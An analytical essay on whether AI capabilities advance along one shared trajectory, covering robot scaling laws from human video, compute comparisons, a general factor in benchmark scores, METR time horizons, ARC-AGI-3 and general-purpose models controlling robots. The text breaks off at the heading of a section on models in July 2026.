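The experiment was well designed. Dyna trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of data, and each larger set contained the smaller ones and kept the same mix of sources. gmagazine's summary of the company's technical report gives the results for each version. The error column shows how well each version predicted movements in robot recordings before any training on robots. Dyna measured the task scores after training each version on at most ten hours of robot data per task.

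| Hours of human video | Prediction error on robot recordings | Average score on 14 robot tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% |

The company's fitted exponent for the robot recordings is −0.0713, so ten times the video cuts the error by about 15%. Halving the error would take nearly 17,000 times the video. If the starting point were a million hours, that would be about two hours of footage from every person alive. For recordings of people, the exponent is −0.0184, so ten times the video cuts the error by 4%.

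The robot error in the table fell by 29% between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, but by only 3% in the step before and 6% in the step after, which is less even than the "smooth and predictable" improvement Dyna Robotics describes. These four points could fit either a power law or a single jump.

The last rise in the task scores also came mostly from one task, the lockbox. If all 14 tasks count equally, it accounts for more than six of the eight points gained between 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours, and the other 13 gained less than two points on average. Dyna's announcement reports a larger improvement, from 20% to between 80% and 90%. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, in the newsletter topicqueue, traces that figure to a single manufacturing task. Dyna also designed and scored the tests, but others could check part of the result because 27 of the 39 tasks in the robot recordings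 come from a public dataset.

Success can come suddenly, as it did with the lockbox, even when error falls smoothly. Suppose a job takes 100 small movements and one bad movement ruins it. If each movement is right 95% of the time, the robot succeeds in less than 1% of attempts. At 99% it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. So a company can have an accurate scaling law for prediction error and still not know when its robot will be able to open the box.

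The effect of adding data also depends on whose movements the model is predicting. In another experiment, Dyna kept the amount of video with labelled movements at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours of unlabelled video. The error on robot recordings fell by about two thirds, from 0.340 to 0.120. The error on recordings of people rose slightly, so the benefit of the extra video would not have been visible from those recordings alone.

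Other studies also support the view that robot models learn from more human video, though they don't all report the same formula. *EgoScale* (2026) reports a log-linear law for 20,854 hours of video, which normally means that the loss falls by the same amount each time the data double. Such a law can't hold forever, because the loss would eventually fall below zero, but over a short range it looks much like a power law. In that study, lower loss was associated with better performance on real robots. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) measured closed-loop success directly and found that the variety of the video mattered as well as its length.

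In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that robot policies did better at unfamiliar tasks when they had practised a larger and more varied set. Scale here means the number of practice tasks, so the result can't be plotted on the same axis as hours of video or operations of compute.

### How much compute robot models use

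Even if every field followed the same scaling law, a field that used less compute would probably be behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated that, as of August 2025, the largest robot models for handling objects typically used about 1% of the compute of the largest AI models in other fields. That month, its fitted trend for the leading robot models stood at about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and its trend for the leading models of all kinds stood at about 2.2 × 10²⁶.

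Both trends had risen at a similar pace since 2018, by a factor of roughly 4.5 a year for robot models and five for the rest. The robot models of August 2025 had reached the level the overall trend reached in September 2022, about three years earlier. To someone who holds the single-trajectory view, robotics seems to be following the same path after a later start.

However, Epoch AI counts all the compute that went into a robot model's parameters, including the pretraining of its backbone on text and images. The most it found for robot training alone was about 10²³ operations, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, which is about 0.05% of the overall trend level. Most of the 1% therefore comes from pretraining on text and images. Epoch AI also left out Gemini Robotics because it lacked information, and its estimates predate GEN-0, GEN-1 and Dyna-2, so the gap may have changed.

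Epoch AI doubts that a lack of compute is holding robots back. Several of the laboratories that build the best robot models also train far larger models for other purposes, and could presumably use more compute on robots if it helped. Epoch AI suggests that scarce robot data and hardware limits are more likely reasons. In the first formula, scarce data makes B/Dᵝ large, and increasing N does not reduce it.

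### Similar curves and separate data

The claim that these fields share scaling laws therefore holds up well if taken loosely. In language, driving and robotics, error falls fairly regularly as developers add data or compute, and in driving and robotics there is some evidence that real or simulated performance improves as error falls. Robot models could have stopped improving after 10,000 hours of data, which would have made the single-trajectory view very hard to defend.

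There is much less evidence for the strict claim that the exponents are similar. Waymo's best split between model size and data differs from that of language models, and its exponents for loss vary between types of road user. Exponents are also hard to compare across fields because Waymo measured cross-entropy against compute, while Dyna measured squared error against hours of video. Taking the square root of Dyna's error would halve its exponent, even though the robot's performance would be the same.

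Even identical exponents would not show that progress in one field transfers to another, because each field may need its own data. Developers scale language models with more text and compute, but Waymo's models need more driving data. Data on robot movements can't be scraped from the web, and even huge collections cover the physical world thinly. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) calls this a "qualitatively different scaling bottleneck".

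Cheaper compute links progress across fields because it lets developers in every field train larger models. The fields could therefore improve together for years even if their researchers learned nothing from one another. Someone who forecast progress in robotics from progress in language models would then often be right, as long as robot developers could also find enough data to use the additional compute.

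The best answer available to the single-trajectory view is that the data are not as separate as they look. One way to express this is to extend the first formula:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(D + kD′)ᵝ

D is the amount of data from the field itself, D′ is the amount from elsewhere, and k is how much a unit of D′ is worth in units of D. If k is zero, the fields are separate. If k is 0.01, a million hours of another kind of recording would be worth 10,000 hours of robot data, which is a lot.

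Waymo's study provides one estimate of k. The team trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on the movements of its own car. Ten miles of observing others were worth two to three miles of demonstration, so k was between 0.2 and 0.3. This estimate is probably too high, because Waymo's own cars recorded both kinds of data on the same roads. Results from Dyna-2 and the two Generalist models show that k is also above zero for recordings of human hands.

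The value of outside data can depend on how much a model has already learned in its own field. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that human video helped robot models most when their earlier training covered many tasks, places and types of robot. So k may rise as robot data improve, and progress would then spread more easily than it does now. The finding also means that, at least in those experiments, human video could not replace varied robot data.

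All these exchanges are between one kind of physical movement and another. A person's hand has more in common with a robot's gripper than a mathematical proof does. None of these studies varied the amount of mathematics or code in training and measured the effect on a robot's or a car's performance. The value of k for mathematics and code matters most to the single-trajectory view, but it can't be obtained from the scaling curves published so far.

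## Whether test scores reveal one general ability

Scaling curves can't show whether progress in mathematics or code carries over to other fields, because each curve covers a single field. But many models have taken the same tests in several fields, so researchers can check whether the models that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at everything else. If they do, one underlying ability may be the reason. Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people for more than a century, and AI researchers now use their methods and argue over some of the same questions.

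### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models on each test, so it is less affected when one test's scores bunch up near 100%.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, was responsible. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different cognitive tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and that the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

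One way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis. Its first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of what remains. For two tests with correlation r, scaled to have the same spread, the first component captures (1 + r)/2 of the variation, which is 95% if r is 0.9 but still 50% if the tests are uncorrelated. For ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 with one another, it captures 55%, compared with 10% if they are uncorrelated. Factor analysis is a similar method designed to set aside the variation specific to each test.

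Neither method shows why the scores correlate. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that g could appear without a single underlying mental capacity, if each test draws on many small abilities, some of them shared with other tests. The statistical pattern can therefore be real while its cause is unknown, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this distinction to AI.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

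Most models have taken only some of the tests, and newer models tend to take harder ones, so a simple average would be misleading. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe a way round this that resembles chess ratings. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and tests on one scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and the slope α determines how sharply the test separates models whose capability is close to D. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

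Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores, without using release dates. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

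The formula gives each model only one C, so the index assumes a single dimension and can't be used to find how many there are. Ho and colleagues themselves call the assumption over-simplified. The distances between models on the scale are also less reliable than their order. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and points out that the choice of S-curve largely determines whether a step from 130 to 140 counts as the same improvement as one from 140 to 150.

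Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and for software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that their parallel rise does not show that the two fields advance at the same speed, because the method scales both versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### One large component and a smaller one

Checking whether one dimension is enough requires the individual scores. Epoch AI grouped tests into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and compared them in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test. The single-trajectory view predicts this result, at least for these categories, though some pairs of tests had as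 few as five models in common.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance. The tests that contributed most to it all had positive weights, from 0.19 to 0.30, although they ranged from graduate science questions to programming and video games. Many scores were missing and were estimated from the most similar cases, which may have made the tests look more alike than they are.

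The second component was only borderline significant, and the rest were no larger than random data would produce. The second component's weights were positive for tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as office work (0.42) and operating a computer (0.35), and negative for understanding video (−0.35), simple visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark (−0.26). The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The Claude models did better on agentic tasks, and worse on vision and mathematics, than their general level would suggest. The data end in 2025, so newer versions may differ.

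The clearest division on this component is between companies. Vision and hard mathematics fall on the same side, though one might expect them to fall on opposite sides if perception and reasoning were the natural layers of an AI system.

### How much of the correlation comes from the passage of time

Later models are usually better at everything, and this alone can produce very high correlations between test scores. In the following example, five successive models take two tests, and scores on both rise by an average of ten points per model.

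| Model | Test A | Test B | Trend | A minus trend | B minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 29 | 30 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | 39 | 42 | 40 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | 48 | 50 | 50 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 59 | 58 | 60 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | 72 | 71 | 70 | +2 | +1 |

The correlation between the raw scores is about 0.99, and the first component captures more than 99% of the variation. Multiplying the last two columns row by row gives −2, −2, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to zero, so the correlation without the trend is zero. A model that did unusually well on test A for its date was no more likely to do unusually well on test B. Any two quantities that rose steadily over the same years, such as a model's mathematics score and the price of a train ticket, would look just as closely related as the raw scores.

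Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, and it covers models from 2019 to 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer checked how much of the pattern remains in real data, using 19 models' scores on five tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each test, the first component still explained 77%, and the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. The time trend therefore inflated the general factor in these data but did not create it.

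However, if one underlying ability did rise steadily from year to year, subtracting the trend would remove most of its effect too. The subtraction also leaves other common causes in place, such as model size. Companies often release a large and a small model at the same time, and the large one tends to score higher on every test.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors instead of one. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor and a much weaker one for knowledge and reading. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor was enough. The percentages below come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable.

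| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Comprehension 33%, language modelling 31%, reasoning 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | General factor 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

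The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method based on 18 abilities defined in advance, attributes the conflict to the changing population of models and to tests that are too few and too similar. Factor analysis detects only differences between test-takers, so an ability that all the models have, or that all of them lack, doesn't appear as a factor, however important it is.

The choice of models matters a lot in the 2023 data. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and none of the other 27 models scored above 1.04. Those two models account for nearly four fifths of the variation in reasoning scores, so the factor might look quite different without them. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three-factor model fitted somewhat poorly, although a second statistical method gave similar groups. The three factors also correlated with one another,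 at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them, and finding three factors conflicts less with finding one than it seems to.

Ilić and Gignac studied far more models, 591 in total, but these were not all independent. They started with 3,862 entries on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies partly by comparing names. Many of the remaining models were presumably adaptations of the same few originals. They also note that none of their 12 tests measured spatial ability, which probably inflated the general factor. For that reason, they avoided calling this factor "artificial general intelligence".

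Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening. The first component explained 92% of the variance on the five tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies specialising, but there were only seven models in each period, and a second factor was never statistically significant.

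Krakauer's evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another is also weaker than it looks. The evidence is that most correlations between tests are negative after the general component is subtracted. But the five tests have almost equal weights in that component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that vary equally and always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like. Krakauer found an average of −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and graduate science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

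Including people would change the factors again, because no single ranking of people and models would fit both clock reading and mathematics. People read analogue clocks better than the best model does, but very few could match a model's gold medal in mathematics.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI proposes two explanations for why scores rise together. On the deep explanation, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. On the contingent explanation, there are many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores would then rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities for every release.

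Both explanations lead to the same equation:

score = w × x + noise

Here w depends on the test and x depends on the model. x is the model's general ability under the deep explanation, and how much work the developer put into the model across all fields under the contingent one. The correlations and the first component are the same either way, so no analysis of such scores can determine what x is.

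If the deep explanation is right, a developer who works on only one field will improve the model in other fields as well. Under the contingent explanation, the other fields don't improve, and Epoch AI concludes that developers would have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. General progress could still continue for years, but only in fields where someone kept paying.

AI history contains examples of both narrow and broad ability. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Language models trained to predict web text soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks, without being trained for those tasks.

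Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell and colleagues' results are also evidence for this explanation. Models with additional training in following instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50), which shouldn't happen if developers can only raise or lower one ability.

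There is also evidence that abilities spread. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models do nearly as well at rebuilding software in rarely used programming languages as in common ones, but it lists the cause of the correlations as an open question. The strict version of each explanation therefore looks wrong, and it remains uncertain how far an improvement spreads.

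### No robots or cars in the tests

This uncertainty is greatest for physical action. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks in the current index, which covers 264 models. None of these benchmarks tests physical control, such as operating a robot or driving a car. The tests used by Burnell, by Ilić and Gignac, and in Krakauer's main analysis are all text-only.

Perception is only a small part of the index. In one test, models predict what will happen in pictures of simple physical scenes, and in others, they operate a computer using what is on the screen. Epoch AI suggests that its chess test may measure spatial reasoning, but its *Chess Puzzles* (2025) explains that models receive the position as a line of text rather than an image.

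Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports its author's impression that visual and spatial reasoning lags behind reasoning about text, though it is improving rapidly. In one informal test, staff laid out the labelled parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored about 40%. As with the analogue clocks, a low score doesn't by itself show a separate ability.

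The general factor is thus good evidence that mathematics, coding, knowledge and some computer use have improved together, but it is not evidence for or against including control of physical movement. Supporters of the single-trajectory view can reasonably guess that the factor, which already covers several categories, may well extend to another. However, all those categories consist of tasks that a model can do on a computer, where no object can slip and a slow answer usually carries no penalty.

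Adding a robot benchmark would help only if many models took it and their scores differed. If 40 models all failed to pick up a plate, their scores would not correlate with scores on any other test, even if picking up plates and writing proofs depended on the same ability.

### How to separate the two explanations

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that their developers could not have prepared for, then checking whether the scores follow the general component. Its *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) comes close to such a test. It has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI keeps the game secret so that companies can't train for it. Models have improved at these puzzles, even though it seems unlikely that anyone trained them on this game specifically.

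This counts against the strictest contingent explanation, but the game may not be very unusual for the models. Their training data could include web pages about it, and its puzzles resemble the chess puzzles. Epoch AI admits that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data. Even if the scores followed the general component perfectly, the reason might be that better models had more training of every kind.

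An experiment would avoid that last problem. A developer could make two copies of a model and give both the same amount of further training, one on mathematics and the other on more of the general text the model had already seen. Both would then take secret tests in other fields. Suppose the mathematics training raised the first copy's mathematics scores from the level expected of a model at 145 on Epoch AI's scale to the level expected at 150. Its score on a secret test with WeirdML's difficulty and slope should then rise from 49% to about 59% if the deep explanation is right, but stay at about 49% if the contingent explanation is right.

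Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would require each copy to attempt about 400 separate tasks, four times the number of mystery puzzles. The developer should also repeat the experiment with another field, such as coding, in place of mathematics, because the gains might spread in only one direction.

General-purpose models have begun to control robots directly, so the same two copies could then control the same robot. Both would need identical cameras, motor-control software and time limits per answer, so that a difference in speed was not mistaken for a difference in ability. If the mathematics copy did better on the secret written tests but no better with the robot, the models would have a general ability that does not extend to physical action.

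## How fast different abilities improve

Abilities that improve together can still improve at very different speeds, and comparing those speeds requires a common unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

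### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. One of the longer ones is an eight-hour job of making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI then tried each task about eight times. The team fitted this formula to the results:

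P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. The average β on METR's tasks is about 0.6. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon should perform as follows:

| Human time for the task | log₂ h − log₂ t | Predicted success |
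|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −3 | 14% |

The same model would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This agrees with the data, in which 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, and growth seemed faster from 2024.

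### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, extended the comparison to nine benchmarks. For the many that reported only an overall score, METR assumed β was 0.6, estimated how long each task takes a person, and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score. It warned that any single result was noisy.

In software, science questions and mathematics, horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On tests of visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled only about every 20 months. METR used a separate method for Tesla because driving already has a natural measure, the average time between failures.

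Inaccurate clicking was probably not the only weakness limiting models' computer use. OSWorld reported that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined, which suggested that one weak component was holding back a capable model. But models also did badly on WebArena, another test of computer use, where they could read the structure of a web page as text.

### A lag and a difference in rate

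Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months goes through 15 doublings and grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months goes through three and grows eightfold.

Suppose computer use is 50 times behind software and both double every four months. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, so computer use would reach software's present level in a little under two years. Software would have improved by the same factor in that time, so the ratio would still be 50 and computer use would still lag by a little under two years.

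If two fields start with the same horizon, but one field's horizon doubles every four months and the other's every 20, the ratio between them doubles every five months. The faster field's horizon is about five times as long after one year and about 4,000 times as long after five years. The slower field also falls further behind in time, because it needs 20 months for each doubling that the faster one completes in four.

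Even within METR's main cluster, doubling times of two to six months vary widely by this standard. Over five years, doubling every six months gives a thousandfold increase, while doubling every two months gives a billionfold one, so the rates were similar only compared with Tesla's.

### Where the three series stood by late 2026

Software horizons have kept growing, and METR has struggled to make its tasks keep up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours. That month Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours by early March and that the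 forecast looked much too low.

The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 24 times the roughly 100 minutes METR reported for software in 2025. However, most of the human completion times behind the new figure are estimates.

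With β at 0.6, the rise in the best OSWorld score from roughly 12% to 66.3% implies that the horizon for computer use grew at least 22-fold. The best score is now close to the human score. But most OSWorld tasks take a person only a few minutes, so even a perfect score would not establish a horizon of a day or a week, and the test can't show whether computer use has caught up with software.

The driving series, which ends in mid-2025, shows no similar catch-up. If Tesla's rate of improvement has held since July 2025, its system now goes about 1.8 times as long between failures as it did then, while a horizon that doubled every four months would have grown 19-fold. But Tesla's rate covers only one company's product, and Waymo was already running taxis without drivers. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers show how safe its cars are, but they don't provide a doubling time to compare with Tesla's.

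### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

Models caught up much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

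ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups for the previous version of the model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. These changes raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort, and from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning switched off.

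Much of the remaining gap therefore came from how memory was handled rather than from the model's ability to work out the games. Supporters of the layered view would expect this, since replacing one component removed the bottleneck. But scores in the standard setup still rose by about 70 percentage points in eight months without that replacement.

GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently. ARC Prize had expected AIs to need many more moves than people, even on games the AIs could solve. On the adapted setup, the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. It tracked each game in its own compact notation, recording positions, rules and planned moves.

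This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can learn an unfamiliar system by acting on it, which is closer to what a robot must do than answering exam questions. However, developers could have trained on similar games after March, so the speed of the rise doesn't show that progress elsewhere caused it. The games also have fixed rules and pause until the player moves. A robot must handle objects that keep moving while it decides what to do, such as a falling glass, and that don't always respond the same way to the same push.

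### Where human time is a poor measure

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Questions about videos fit this condition poorly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip, and a person can skip through the film to find the answer. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison. It also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed at it.

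Even for software, the same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of computer use, this alone could explain why its horizon grew quickly from two minutes, and growth could slow later.

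Estimates of the doubling times are more stable than estimates of the horizons themselves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that allowing for uncertainty in the time humans take on the tasks changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in these human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

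A 50% success rate is also far too low for a machine that can hurt someone. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. If the formula held that far, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. Similarly, if a car's risk of failure is constant and it has a 50% chance of driving 100 miles without a failure, it can drive only about 1.5 miles with a 99% chance of avoiding one.

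### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy ones. According to Faisal, models in METR's November tests had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and none of the designs was good enough.

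OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for work its own staff assigned to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

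These figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below the horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. With β at 0.6, the rises correspond to a doubling every three to four months, which is much closer to the rate on METR's tasks. Agents' performance on real work would then be behind their performance on the benchmarks but not falling further behind, unless staff changed which tasks they gave to the agents.

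Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a less favourable conclusion using an 80% success rate. At that level, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR didn't measure those horizons directly. But the two findings could both be correct if agents' ability to finish long jobs some of the time is improving faster than their ability to finish short jobs reliably. That would be a problem for robots and self-driving cars, which need reliability most.

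### What unequal rates show about causes

The claim that fields improve at similar speeds is roughly true for many tasks done on a computer, but Tesla's slow progress is evidence against extending it to driving. METR had little data on robots. Its list of future work included collecting task-by-task results from RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks.

Unequal rates don't rule out a common cause. Suppose one underlying ability, G, affects every field, but to a different degree:

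log₂ h = a + kG

Here a and k are constants that differ between fields. If G rises by one unit every four months, a field with k = 1 doubles its horizon every four months, and a field with k = 0.2 doubles it every 20 months. The two fields improve at different rates even though G drives all the improvement in both. Equal rates wouldn't establish a common cause, since they could also arise under the contingent explanation.

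Changes in the rates are more informative. If G starts to rise twice as fast, every field's doubling time should halve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on a version of WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, and suggests that recent training had not focused on that kind of test. This pattern fits separate causes better than a single G, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison.

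Tesla's results also come from a system built for driving, while the software, mathematics and computer-use results come from general-purpose models. Tesla's slower rate could therefore be due to the difficulty of physical control, or to the separate data, hardware and engineering behind its system. Testing general-purpose models on controlling machines directly would help to separate these explanations.

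## General-purpose models controlling robots directly

From mid-2026, research teams connected general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra to robot arms, legged robots and humanoids without training them on the tasks. This is a strong test of transfer. If such a model picks up a cup with its parameters unchanged, the skill must come from its earlier training, which was presumably mostly on text, code and images. A VLA may instead have learned to do so from thousands of recordings of robots picking up cups.

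*JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 models as robot controllers, describes work of this kind as using models with no robot training. Outsiders can confirm only that nobody retrained the models for the test. OpenAI may have included robot recordings or simulated physical tasks in GPT-6 Astra's training data. If it did, some of the transfer would be from one robotics task to another, and the test would be weaker evidence that other training transfers to robotics.

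### Direct and hybrid control

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. At each turn, GPT-6 Astra received images from three cameras, the positions of a robot's two arms and a written task. It responded with a target position, orientation and opening width for one or both grippers. Software with no learned parts rejected impossible targets and calculated the joint movements for the rest. After the robot moved, the model received new images and a measure of how far the gripper was from its target. It could repeat this cycle up to 100 times per attempt.

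In direct control, the general-purpose model issues the robot's commands itself, as it did here. In hybrid control, it supervises or instructs a trained controller that produces most of the motion. For example, a controller such as π0.5 might generate a series of movements, which the general-purpose model accepts, changes or replaces.

### Claude and other models in July 2026

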